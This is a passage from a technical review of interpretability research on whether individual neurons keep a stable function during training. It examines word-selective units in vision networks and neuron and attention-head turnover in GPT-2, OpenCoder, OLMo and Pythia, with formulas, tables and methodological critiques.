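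CEA's *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), a summary from the French research organisation involved in the study, describes how the network first learned to recognise pictures of objects and scenes, and then 1,000 written words in different positions, sizes, fonts and cases. In one version, all the neurons in the last hidden layer were connected to all the outputs, while in another, only some were connected to the outputs for words. A small set of neurons became selective for words, and the match with the brain region was especially good when the connections were restricted. Removing these neurons impaired the network's reading but not its recognition of pictures. The word-selective neurons responded to particular letters at a certain distance from the beginning or end of the word, or to pairs of letters.

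A follow-up, *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (Agrawal and Dehaene, 2024), included a control for the effect of extra training. Agrawal and Dehaene trained a network on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then continued training some copies on both pictures and 1,000 words, and others on pictures alone for equally long. In the second-to-last layer, the picture-only networks had an average of 4.2 neurons selective for a given script, compared with 40 to 100 in the networks that had learned to read. Accuracy on pictures hardly changed, at 36.8% before and 36.4% after.

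So almost all of the word-selective neurons became selective because of the words, not the additional training. But these numbers don't show what those neurons responded to before. A neuron counted as word-selective if it responded more to words than to other categories such as faces and objects. It could do so by switching from objects to words, by keeping its old responses and adding a strong one to words, or by beginning to respond after being mostly inactive. The stable accuracy on pictures makes a large loss of useful object responses less likely, but other neurons could have compensated for those that switched.

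The most direct evidence on this question comes from a student thesis, *Topographic Neural Networks show neural recycling of labile units during reading acquisition*. It used a topographic network, in which neurons have positions on a sheet and neighbours tend to respond to similar things. The thesis reports that learning to read recycled "labile" neurons, which previously had little or no specialisation. If so, these neurons did not retune in the full sense, because they had no strong preference to give up. This may not be true of the networks of Hannagan and colleagues or Agrawal and Dehaene, which have a different architecture.

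Other evidence suggests that a neuron may need to change very little to become word-selective. In Agrawal and Dehaene's study, networks that had learned English words had more neurons selective for Malayalam, which they had never seen, than for Chinese. The researchers think this is because both English and Malayalam have rounded letters. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trained networks to predict the responses of category-selective brain regions without any pictures of the preferred category in the training data. The networks still mostly preferred that category. A neuron that detects certain curves and strokes in ordinary pictures might thus respond strongly to letters when it first sees them, and training on words would only need to strengthen this response.

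Neurons plausibly change more when the task changes than during ordinary training, because a new task rewards different responses, but the studies don't allow a direct comparison. Zhou and colleagues counted label changes across all 256 neurons after retraining, but for ordinary training they describe only six neurons. The two retraining experiments also differ, because Agrawal and Dehaene's network had to keep recognising the old pictures while it learned to read, whereas Zhou and colleagues replaced the old task, so nothing in the new training rewarded a neuron for continuing to detect white dogs. To find out how many of their label changes were due to the new task, one could train the original AlexNet on its old pictures for the same number of additional steps and count how many of the 256 labels change anyway.

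## Do neurons in language models settle on a function?

The evidence from language models is mixed. In some studies, most of the observed neurons keep their status over 100,000 training steps or more. In others, the neurons that matter most for a fact or a piece of grammar keep changing until training ends. The studies choose their neurons in different ways, so it helps to check what each one counts as staying the same.

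### Neurons that recur across models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. They correlated neurons' activations across the models over 100 million tokens and found that 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. They call these neurons universal and report that most have a clear interpretation. A neuron that develops independently in several models probably does something that reliably reduces the training loss, so universal neurons are a good place to look for stable functions.

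*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* follows such neurons through training. The first version of the paper covers five GPT-2 Small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, or 25%, 50% and 75% of their training. It identifies universal neurons by their excess correlation:

$$\varrho_k = \max_{\ell}\,\operatorname{corr}(a_k, b_\ell) \;-\; \max_{\ell}\,\operatorname{corr}(a_k, \tilde b_\ell)$$

Here *a*ₖ is the activation of neuron *k* in one model over five million tokens, *b*_ℓ is the activation of a neuron in another model, and *b̃*_ℓ is a random mixture of that other model's neurons. The first term is the highest correlation between neuron *k* and any neuron in the other model. The second is its highest correlation with any of the mixtures, which contain the same information but no longer correspond to single neurons. Subtracting the second term corrects for chance, since the best of thousands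 of correlations can be fairly high by luck. If the two terms are 0.85 and 0.25, the neuron's excess correlation is 0.60.

The researchers compared one reference model with each of the other four separately. They counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation with any one of those models was above 0.5, so a "universal" neuron may have a counterpart in only one other model. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at the first checkpoint to 5.6% at the second and 5.7% at the third.

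Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This share, called the persistence probability, would be about 6% if the universal neurons at the two checkpoints were unrelated, so the result is strong evidence of stability. Persistence was above 90% in the last two of the 12 layers and lowest in the lower-middle layers. It was slightly lower over 200,000 steps than over 100,000, which the paper attributes to gradual drift.

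Some of the neurons that stopped counting as universal may have changed very little. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share of universal neurons at the last checkpoint, from 5.7% to 11.3%. Many neurons are therefore close to the threshold, and a small change could move them across it.

However, a neuron could stay universal while changing what it responds to. A simple check would be to see whether its counterpart in the other model is the same neuron both times. If the pair still matches 100,000 steps later, both neurons have probably kept their responses, because matched neurons in two separately trained models are unlikely to switch to the same new function at the same time.

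The paper also reports that setting all universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, whereas doing the same to all non-universal neurons hardly changed them. This would mean that GPT-2 Small works almost as well without 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The researchers may have removed only a sample of the non-universal neurons, since they describe them as a control in their method.

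### A neuron for "work"

Takahashi and colleagues followed a single unit in much more detail. By the end of training, entry 894 of the hidden state in their sparse language model responded selectively to the word "work". It did so only in the lower layers during the first 1,000 of 20,000 training steps, and later in nearly all layers.

They also tested whether the unit affects what the model writes by adding a constant to its activation in layer 22 and asking the model to continue a story. The model wrote about a power plant and an engine. These topics are closer to work in the physical sense than to jobs, but the result shows that the unit influences the text.

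The selectivity may not have come from learning alone. Takahashi and colleagues gradually tightened the limit on active entries to 64 over the first fifth of training, or 4,000 steps. The response to "work" therefore spread through the layers at least partly while the researchers were forcing the model to use fewer units. An ordinary model might not have developed such a unit, or might have developed it later.

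Takahashi and colleagues also chose this unit from those that were selective in the trained model, then traced it back through training. Any unit chosen this way will seem to become more selective over time. To find out how often units settle, one would also have to follow units that are selective early in training, because some of them may lose their preference. The chart of unit 894 marks only where it responds selectively to "work", so it doesn't show whether the unit preferred another word before.

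### Neurons that predict test answers

*Triple Phase Transitions* examines many neurons at once. The researchers gave OLMo-2 multiple-choice questions and recorded each neuron's activation at the end of the prompt. For each neuron, they fitted a linear model that predicts this activation from which option is correct, and tested it on a held-out fifth of the questions. A neuron scores high if its activation depends on the correct option.

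The scores of neurons in the later layers rose steadily across three checkpoints, taken after 302 billion, 1,259 billion and 3,896 billion training tokens. Some neurons came to score high on all the tests, and others on only some. In layer 25, neurons' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and ARC, a test of school science, had a correlation of 0.864. Their scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, were almost uncorrelated with either (0.029 and 0.027).

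The researchers interpret this as growing specialisation, but a neuron's score can rise without any change in the neuron. Suppose a neuron pushes the model towards answering "B". Early in training, the model often picks B when another answer is correct, so the neuron's activation reveals little about the right answer. Once the model has learned to answer correctly, the neuron is active mainly when B is right, so its score rises even though its function is the same. The researchers mention answer format as a characteristic that may determine which tests share neurons.

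The results also don't show whether the same neurons score high at each checkpoint. The researchers compared the distribution of scores, which can shift upwards even if different neurons score highest at each checkpoint. The study is therefore evidence that later layers become more informative about the answer, but not that individual neurons settle on a function.

### The neurons behind Python constructs

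Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B is the most detailed record of turnover so far. It follows the carrier sets of 169 Python constructs through 35 checkpoints between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens, with a constant learning rate. Before looking at the data, Wilam wrote down the hypothesis that most of the sets would eventually stop changing, but the data refuted this.

The study compares how well the model predicts code, how much it depends on the current carriers, and which neurons the carriers are. Only 16 of the constructs allow the first two measurements, because only these have positions where the grammar determines what comes next. After `for x in y`, for example, Python requires a colon. Wilam also included positions where the grammar makes a particular kind of continuation likely, which gave 24 loss curves for the 16 constructs.

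The model learned these positions early. During the first 84 billion tokens, about 4% of training, the loss fell for 15 of the 24 curves, stayed flat for six and rose for three. During the remaining 96%, the loss stayed flat for 20, rose for four and fell for none. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, the final loss was about 0.09 nats, or a probability of roughly 91% for the correct token.

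The model was still learning. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling, and it was still far from perfect at predicting where a loop's variable would appear again. The claim that its behaviour had settled applies only to a narrow set of predictions that the grammar makes easy.

To find out how much the model relied on the carriers, Wilam removed them and measured the increase in loss, then subtracted the average increase from removing random sets of the same size:

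| Training tokens | Median extra loss (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs where the carriers mattered more than all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 8 of 16 |

Wilam concludes that the model's reliance on its carriers grows until the end of training, but the evidence is better for the first part of training than for the rest. Between 84 billion tokens and the end, the median rose from 0.25 to 0.40, but the intervals overlap almost completely and the number of constructs in the last column didn't change. A safer conclusion is that the model relied on its current carriers at least as much at the end as after 84 billion tokens.

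Meanwhile, the carriers kept changing. The share of a set that had left it by a later checkpoint, after subtracting the 16% that two measurements of the same checkpoint would show, fell as follows:

| Steps between checkpoints | Part of training | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | First 84 billion tokens | 54% | 19% |
| 20,000–30,000 | After 84 billion tokens | 40% | 30% |
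| 50,000–100,000 | After 84 billion tokens | 53% | 35% |

The change slowed greatly, but it was still about twice the measurement noise at the end. None of the 169 sets settled, although the method could have missed gradual settling late in training.

The model continued to represent the constructs even as the neurons that responded most strongly to them changed. A linear probe, which can use all the neurons, identified the constructs with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at each of the three checkpoints where Wilam ran it.

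### Neurons that leave and come back

Many of the changes were temporary. The study recorded about 18 million departures, in which a neuron left a construct's carrier set between two neighbouring checkpoints. The neuron later returned to the same set in 57% of cases, while only 17% of comparison neurons that were also outside the set at that moment later joined it. The median absence was 10,000 steps, and a quarter of absences lasted more than 58,000.

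Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of neurons able to carry the construct, with a changing sample of them carrying it at each checkpoint. No set ever returned in full. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the set at each checkpoint was always most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint, so the model wasn't switching between a few fixed groups.

The difference between 57% and 17% may overstate the effect of having been a carrier. Wilam chose comparison neurons that were outside the set at the same time, but did not match them on how strongly they responded to the construct. Neurons that have just left the set are often still near the cut-off, while most others outside it are far below, so we would expect former carriers to enter the set more often even if having been a carrier made no difference. A stricter comparison would use neurons with equally strong responses that had never belonged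 to the set. If former carriers still entered more often than those neurons, that would be good evidence of a lasting pool.

The 57% is also an average over the whole record, so it combines neurons that left early and had 2 trillion tokens in which to return with neurons that left just before the last checkpoint and had hardly any. Some of the remaining 43% might have returned if training had continued.

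The study has other limits. A single author analysed one training run of one model, and nobody has replicated the results, although the data and code are public. The prompts are generated Python code, while OpenCoder was trained on 607 languages. The record begins after 4.19 billion tokens, when, for nearly every construct, 5% of the neurons already accounted for half of the squared response. It therefore shows what happened to the carriers only after they had formed.

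### Neurons that matter for facts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, found even faster turnover among neurons that help a model recall facts. They used 906 pairs, such as a country and its capital or an adjective and its opposite, and asked how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer:

$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + \text{output}_v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the residual stream, output_v is what neuron *v* adds to it, and *w* is the correct answer. The score is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. Wang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the largest scores in either direction and compared these sets between successive checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model.

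They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one, known as the Jaccard index. This isn't the share of neurons that stayed. If each of two sets has 100 neurons and they have 50 in common, half the neurons stayed, but the index is 50/150, or 33%. For sets of equal size, an index of *J* means that a share of 2*J*/(1 + *J*) stayed:

| Model | Training step | Jaccard index | Share that stayed |
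|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 70,000 | 10.2% | 19% |
| OLMo-7B | 600,000 | 4.9% | 9% |
| OLMoE | 70,000 | 27% | 43% |
| OLMoE | 200,000 | 17.1% | 29% |
| OLMoE | 1,200,000 | 44.2% | 61% |

Two random sets would share only 1% of their neurons, so even the lowest of these figures is well above chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMoE forms a stable core of important neurons early in training, while OLMo-7B never does.

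The apparent decline in OLMo-7B may come from the spacing of the checkpoints. The later checkpoints are farther apart than the early ones (seemingly 100,000 steps), so a set of neurons has more time to change between them. The average index was 6.3% between steps 10,000 and 70,000 and 6.1% between steps 100,000 and 600,000. If the overlap stayed nearly the same while the gaps grew, the neurons were changing more slowly per step, as they did in OpenCoder. Uneven spacing could also explain the temporary fall in OLMoE at step 200,000, which the paper interprets as a phase of refinement, but it can't explain OLMoE's later rise.

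Some of the turnover must also be noise, since another set of facts would give a somewhat different top 1% at the same checkpoint. The published overlaps don't correct for this noise. One could estimate it by ranking the neurons separately on each half of the facts and comparing the two rankings.

Despite the turnover, OLMo-7B depended heavily on its most important neurons. Without the top 1%, the share of questions for which the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens fell by about 96%, compared with about 35% in OLMoE. Like the OpenCoder result, this suggests that a model can rely on a set of neurons whose members keep changing. But a large reduction is less surprising because Wang and colleagues chose the neurons for their effect on these facts.

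The difference between the two models may not be due to their architecture alone. They trained on different mixtures of text, and OLMoE trained for twice as many steps. OLMoE also sends each token to only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer, so only an eighth of the layer's neurons can contribute at a time. If the important neurons always came from the same eighth, two sets chosen at random from it would share 8% of their neurons instead of 1%. That increase is far too small to explain the 61%.

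*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) also studies how OLMo-7B learns facts, but it tracks attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. It reports that the model first relies on general-purpose components, which later specialise. If so, a block could settle on a kind of fact while the most important neurons inside it keep changing.

### Stable experts with changing neurons

OLMoE looks less settled in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. As described earlier, its ranking of neurons by importance had a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints but only 0.34 between the first and last. The study calculates the importance of neuron *i* from the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

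$$I_i = \lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \left(p(t)\,a_i(t)\right)^2}$$

Here **v**ᵢ is the neuron's value vector, *a*ᵢ(*t*) is its activation on token *t*, and *p*(*t*) is the weight the model gives the neuron's expert for that token. If the model doesn't choose the expert, *p*(*t*) is zero. A neuron could therefore become less important just because its expert received fewer tokens.

To test this, the researchers looked for neighbouring checkpoints between which the ranking of neurons changed considerably but at most 5% of the tokens' routing moved to other experts. They found 240 such cases in OLMoE, each for one layer and one kind of text. In 209 of them, both conditions also held on a second collection of text. So neurons can change in importance even when the routing to experts hardly changes.

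The changes also don't seem to be mainly noise. Among the largest 1% of changes in OLMoE, 89% went in the same direction on the second collection of text, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Across all changes, 71% did, which suggests that many of the smaller ones are noise.

As in OpenCoder, the model had distinct sets of neurons for different inputs from early in training, although the neurons in each set changed. After 20 billion tokens, the most important neurons for one kind of text, such as code or mathematics, already overlapped much more between two samples of that kind than between samples of different kinds. This remained true for the rest of training.

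### Why the studies seem to disagree

Neurons' scores at two checkpoints can have a correlation of 0.94 even if about a third of the top-scoring neurons drop out of the top set. If the scores follow a pair of correlated bell curves with a rank correlation of 0.94, about two-thirds of the top 1% at the first checkpoint would still be there at the second. This is close to the 61% that Wang and colleagues found at the end of OLMoE's training. The two studies score neurons differently and may use different gaps between checkpoints, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows that their results don't contradict each other.

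The same calculation also works for a whole training run. The rank correlation between OLMoE's first and last checkpoints is 0.34, at which about a sixth of the top 5% would remain. In OpenCoder, 14% of the carriers identified after 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end. The amount of long-term change may be similar in the two models, even though they are very different.

If each change were independent of the previous ones, 17 steps with a correlation of 0.94 each would lower the overall correlation to about 0.34. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies may therefore come from differences in how far apart each study's checkpoints are.

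The gap can't explain the results for universal neurons, though, because more than 80% of them persisted over 100,000 steps. Here the choice of neurons probably matters most:

| Study | How it chooses neurons | Number of neurons | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | Close match with a neuron in another model | About 5% of all neurons | Over 80% stayed over 100,000 steps |
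| Wilam | Strongest response to one construct | 5% for each construct | About half stayed over 50,000–100,000 steps late in training |
| Wang and colleagues, OLMo-7B | Largest effect on 906 facts | 1% | 9–19% stayed between the checkpoints above |
| Wang and colleagues, OLMoE | Largest effect on 906 facts | 1% | 29–61% stayed between the checkpoints above |

A universal neuron has to respond much like a neuron in another model across millions of tokens of varied text. This requirement favours neurons with strong, distinctive responses, which small changes are unlikely to disturb. A carrier only has to respond more strongly to one construct than 95% of other neurons do. Many carriers are probably neurons with broad or moderate responses that fall just above the cut-off.

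The two criteria also differ in that neurons can displace one another from a carrier set but not from the set of universal neurons, which makes universal neurons look more stable. A carrier set always has 7,373 members, so whenever one neuron enters it, another has to leave. Any number of neurons can have an excess correlation above 0.5, and the number grew during training.

The size of a set seems to have little effect on its relative rate of change, since the OpenCoder sets changed at nearly the same rate with all six cut-offs. Very small sets chosen for their effect on a single task may change less. Wilam cites a study of subject–verb agreement in which a circuit shrank to a few dozen neurons, most of which then stayed in it.

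Measuring universal neurons and carrier sets in the same model could test these explanations directly. If universal neurons rarely left their carrier sets while other neurons often did, both findings would be correct and would apply to different neurons. If universal neurons left just as often as other neurons, their persistence would be little evidence that they keep their responses to particular concepts.

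### Leaving a carrier set is not retuning

A neuron can drop out of a carrier set just because other neurons have overtaken it, so the turnover in OpenCoder doesn't necessarily show that neurons keep switching functions.

Even if a neuron's response to a construct such as the `for` loop falls, the neuron may not have preferred that construct beforehand. Each of the 169 carrier sets contains 5% of the neurons, so the average neuron belongs to about 8.5 sets. A neuron that responds most strongly to `while` and less strongly to `for` and six other constructs could lose its response to `for` and keep the rest. By the definitions used here, it would have become more selective rather than retuned.

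Wilam reports that 97% of the neurons that clearly left one set joined another. The figure expected by chance was 88%, because most neurons belong to several sets. The extra nine percentage points may reflect some real movement between constructs, but they don't show that the neurons switched to preferring the new construct.

The frequent returns are also evidence against a simple switch in function. If a neuron had permanently switched from detecting `for` to detecting something else, we wouldn't expect it to detect `for` again 10,000 steps later. Its response to `for` more likely weakened for a while and then recovered, perhaps as other neurons temporarily took over part of this function.

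The study is good evidence that the set of neurons responding most strongly to a construct keeps changing. But the published analysis follows these carrier sets as groups, so it can't show how often an individual neuron switches its preference from one construct to another. Finding that out would require looking at each neuron's responses to all 169 constructs and checking whether its preference changed by more than the noise.

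## Can a neuron respond to the same thing but do a different job?

Two neurons in layer 14 of Pythia-1B, an open language model, are active when the subject of a sentence is plural and almost inactive when it is singular. One makes plural verbs such as "are" more likely, and the other makes them less likely. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found this difference in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* by intervening on the neurons and examining what each one adds to the model's internal state. The neurons' activations alone would not show it.

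The same problem arises when we compare checkpoints. To find out whether a neuron's role has changed, researchers have to alter its activation at each checkpoint and see how the model's answer changes.

### Testing what a neuron does

Yao and colleagues studied how language models make verbs agree with their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". An MLP neuron works at a single position in the text, so its activation at "keys" can't directly affect the prediction after "cabinet". Attention heads, the other main component of a transformer, carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Researchers call the set of neurons and heads that together perform a task a circuit.

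The tests use pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The first is the base sentence and the second is the source. The agreement gap *G* is the average of

$$\log\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}$$

over many pairs, with the verb that fits the base sentence always on top. If the model handles agreement correctly, the gap is positive on base sentences and negative on source sentences.

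One test is to ablate a component, using its average activation over many sentences, and measure how much of the gap disappears. Yao and colleagues call this share the component's necessity. In another test, they run the base sentence but give the component the activation it had on the source sentence. How far this moves the gap towards its value on the source sentence is the component's sufficiency:

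$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{base}}-G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{base}}} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{base}}-G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{base}}-G_{\text{source}}}$$

Suppose the gap is 3 on the base sentences and −3 on the source sentences. A gap of 3 means "is" is about 20 times as likely as "are". Ablating a group of ten neurons reduces the gap to 0.9, so their necessity is 2.1 / 3, or 70%. Swapping their activations moves the gap to −0.6, so their sufficiency is 3.6 / 6, or 60%. A sufficiency of 50% here would mean the swap made the two verbs equally likely.

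A component's necessity and sufficiency scores can differ. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "guard" in both singular and plural, and the model needs this signal to handle sentences about guards. Swapping the neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair does nothing, because the activation is the same in both. Replacing it with the average over all nouns could still reduce the gap. The neuron would then have some necessity, but no sufficiency because it doesn't encode whether the subject is singular or plural.

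Ablation also needs a control, since removing enough of any network will damage it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives an example from late checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Ablating the circuit for a multiple-choice task about colours reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, but a random ablation of the same size reduced it to 38–63%. For a smaller version of the circuit, the random ablation did as much damage.

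Testing all 131,072 neurons in Pythia-1B one at a time would be slow, so Yao and colleagues first estimate each neuron's contribution with relevance patching (RelP). This method multiplies the neuron's activation by a gradient, which measures how much the agreement gap would change if the activation rose slightly. If a neuron's activation is 2 and each additional unit would raise the gap by 0.15, its score is 0.3. The gradient comes from a simplified version of the model that treats each non-linear function as a straight line around its current value. The researchers use the scores only to choose which neurons to test with interventions.

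The two factors in this score would be worth recording separately. The activation is the neuron's response, and the gradient shows how the rest of the network uses it. A neuron's score can double because it responds twice as strongly or because the same response now has twice the effect, and only in the second case does the neuron's role change without a change in its response.

The last method, path patching, shows which route a neuron's effect takes. The researchers swap the neuron's activation as before, then repeat the swap while preventing one attention head from passing the change on. If the neuron's sufficiency is 8% in the first run and 2% in the second, the path through that head accounts for six of the eight percentage points.

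### The circuit for subject–verb agreement

Yao and colleagues applied these tests to Pythia-1B and to ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M, trained with different random seeds. They used 400 sentence pairs to choose the candidate neurons and 192 others to evaluate them. An answer counted as correct only if the model scored the right verb above the wrong one in both sentences of a pair.

The models learned subject-verb agreement early. At step 512 they still preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject, and all got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B was correct on 99.0% of the pairs and the median Pythia-410M on 96.9%. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen slightly, to 94.8% and 91.7%. Pythia-1B's remaining errors were all on sentences where the noun nearer the verb differed in number from the subject.

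The neurons and heads behind this behaviour kept changing. At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the neurons at the subject position by RelP score and estimated how many of the top ones they needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They also scored each attention head by the lower of its two values. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, where L15 H7 means head 7 in layer 15:

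| Training step | Neurons needed | Of these, in the previous set | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | | 49.4% | 30.7% | At most 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The circuit shrank greatly during the first 18,000 steps. The later numbers are too imprecise to show a further trend, because the researchers tested only set sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them. Other results also suggest that a few neurons came to do most of the computation. The strongest neuron at the subject position contributed an estimated 0.05 to the agreement gap at step 2,000 and 0.40 at the end, while the whole gap grew only from 3.21 to 3.48.

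As the set shrank, it kept mostly the same neurons. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already there at step 8,000, and 18 were still there at the end. By chance, we would expect almost no overlap between such small sets. But only 70 of the 555 neurons in the set at step 2,000 were still there at step 5,000. The membership of a large set is also less certain. When Yao and colleagues used a different version of the gradient score, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did.

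The Pythia-410M runs were broadly similar. Eight of the ten trained normally, and these needed 345 to 766 neurons at step 2,000. Five of the eight ended with 6 to 14 neurons and a sixth with 29. In the other two, the circuit shrank to 23 and 24 neurons, then grew to 48 and 58 while keeping nearly all of the neurons in the smaller set.

In the two remaining runs, training loss suddenly increased and the old neurons almost completely disappeared from the circuit. In one, none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 were among the 30 at the end, although the increase in loss had not affected the model's agreement accuracy. This is a particularly clear example of neurons losing a role while behaviour stays the same, but it is unknown whether those 12 still responded to plural nouns. In the other run, only one of 35 neurons remained in a set of 255, and the model had lost much of its ability and had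 to relearn it.

The leading attention head at the end of training differed from the one at step 2,000 in Pythia-1B and in six of the ten Pythia-410M runs, including both runs with sudden increases in loss. It was the same in the other four runs, which were half of the eight normal ones.

### When the neurons' signal takes a new route

In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues also used path patching to see how the neurons' effects reached the prediction. At each checkpoint, they examined the 32 highest-scoring neurons at the subject, the preposition and the position where the model predicts the verb. Early in training, most of the effect passed through attention head L15 H7. Later, neurons before layer 13 began to affect the prediction through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end they did so mainly through L13 H7.

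The researchers chose the top 32 neurons afresh at each checkpoint, so neurons new to the set could explain some of this shift, but not all of it. At the subject position, 18 neurons were in the set both at step 8,000, when L15 H7 was twice as important as L13 H7, and at the end, when L13 H7 was by far the most important head. Many of these neurons must have begun to act mainly through a different head.

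This is a modest change in role. The neurons' immediate effect on later computation changed, but their signal still helped the model choose the right verb. A neuron that started to support the wrong verb would have changed its role much more.

It is also unclear whether the neurons themselves changed. L13 H7 may have learned to read a signal that was already in the residual stream, or the neurons' value vectors may have changed, making the signal easier for L13 H7 to use. Path patching shows the new route but can't distinguish these explanations.

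Yao and colleagues measured the neurons' responses only in the finished model. They built a circuit of 18 neurons and one head, L13 H7, with a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. When they left this circuit alone and replaced the activations of the other neurons in the relevant layers, the agreement gap hardly changed. Ten of the 18 neurons act at the subject position, and their average activations were 1.0 to 3.6 on plural nouns, about −0.1 on singular nouns and close to zero on other words.

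It is therefore only inferred that these neurons already responded to plural nouns at step 8,000. The inference is plausible because the set could only be sufficient at that point if it responded differently to singular and plural subjects. But the test sentences used only 16 nouns for people, such as "doctor" and "farmer", so a neuron could have responded to the plurals of some of these nouns early on and become a general plural detector later. In that case, its responses would have broadened while its effect moved to another head. The researchers tested the finished model on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns, and running the same words through the earlier checkpoints would show whether this happened.

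The role of some neurons also depends on the form of the sentence. Adding an adverb such as "often" just before the verb reduced the circuit's sufficiency from 83% to 42%. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons acting at the prediction position work mainly when the preceding words are a noun phrase. Tests of a neuron's role therefore also need to use the same sentences at every checkpoint.

### The same information can help or harm

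*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a study of attention heads, gives better evidence that a network can change how it uses existing information. The study uses a task called indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

Early in training, Pythia models get worse at this task before they get better. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M preferred the right name in only 32% of cases, well below the 50% expected by chance, although its predictions of ordinary text were improving. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal state at the second "John" with its state from a sentence that had another name there. They then measured the change in the model's preference for "Mary", which is the difference between the scores it gives the two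 names before converting them into probabilities:

| | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal preference for the right name | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| Change when the state comes from another sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Change when the state is random | +0.920 | −4.126 |

Disrupting the same position helped the model early in training and harmed it later. Replacing the state there with a random one had almost the same effect as replacing it with one from another sentence, so the result doesn't depend on which name the researchers put in. The effects of similar disruptions at the first "John", at "Mary" and at a control position didn't change sign.

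The reversal fits Dahiya and Blondin's findings about the heads. At step 2,000, a group of 21 heads copied the repeated name into the prediction. Replacing their output with an average from sentences without a repeated name improved the model's preference by 0.804. L8 H9, the head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished model, directed less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000. That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and was 93% at the end of training.

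In a further experiment, copying the weights of L8 H9 from the finished model into the model from step 2,000, with everything else unchanged, raised the preference for the right name from −0.753 to +0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. The same experiment closed 68% of the distance in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. The early model must already have contained the information the late head needs, in a form the head could read, so at least part of the later improvement came from a new way of using existing information.

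These results concern attention heads and the whole internal state at one position, so they don't show that any single neuron kept its responses. L8 H9 changed what it attended to. The same method could help explain what happened to the agreement neurons. Putting the final weights of L13 H7 into Pythia-1B at step 2,000 would show whether the head could already read the neurons' signal. If it could, the neurons' value vectors wouldn't have needed to change for their effects to take the new route. If it couldn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because other parts of the model also changed after step 2,000.

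### Stable methods with changing parts

A model may continue to solve a task in the same way while one component replaces another. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found this for indirect object identification in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits they studied consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

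In the finished models, some heads detect which name has appeared twice, and others pass this information on. "Name-mover" heads use it to copy the right name, and other heads suppress the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues scored each step's contribution by ablating the heads responsible for it and comparing the effect with that of ablating every component that could have affected that step. Once the circuit had formed, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they did not shift dramatically during the rest of training.

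Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after about 30 billion. Another head could predict the next item in a sequence, such as the days of the week, but lost this ability towards the end of training while a head in a later layer became better at it. These heads changed their own behaviour, so they aren't examples of a component that responds as before but does a different job. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) also reports that the most important heads change while a circuit is forming, although the relation they compute stays the same.

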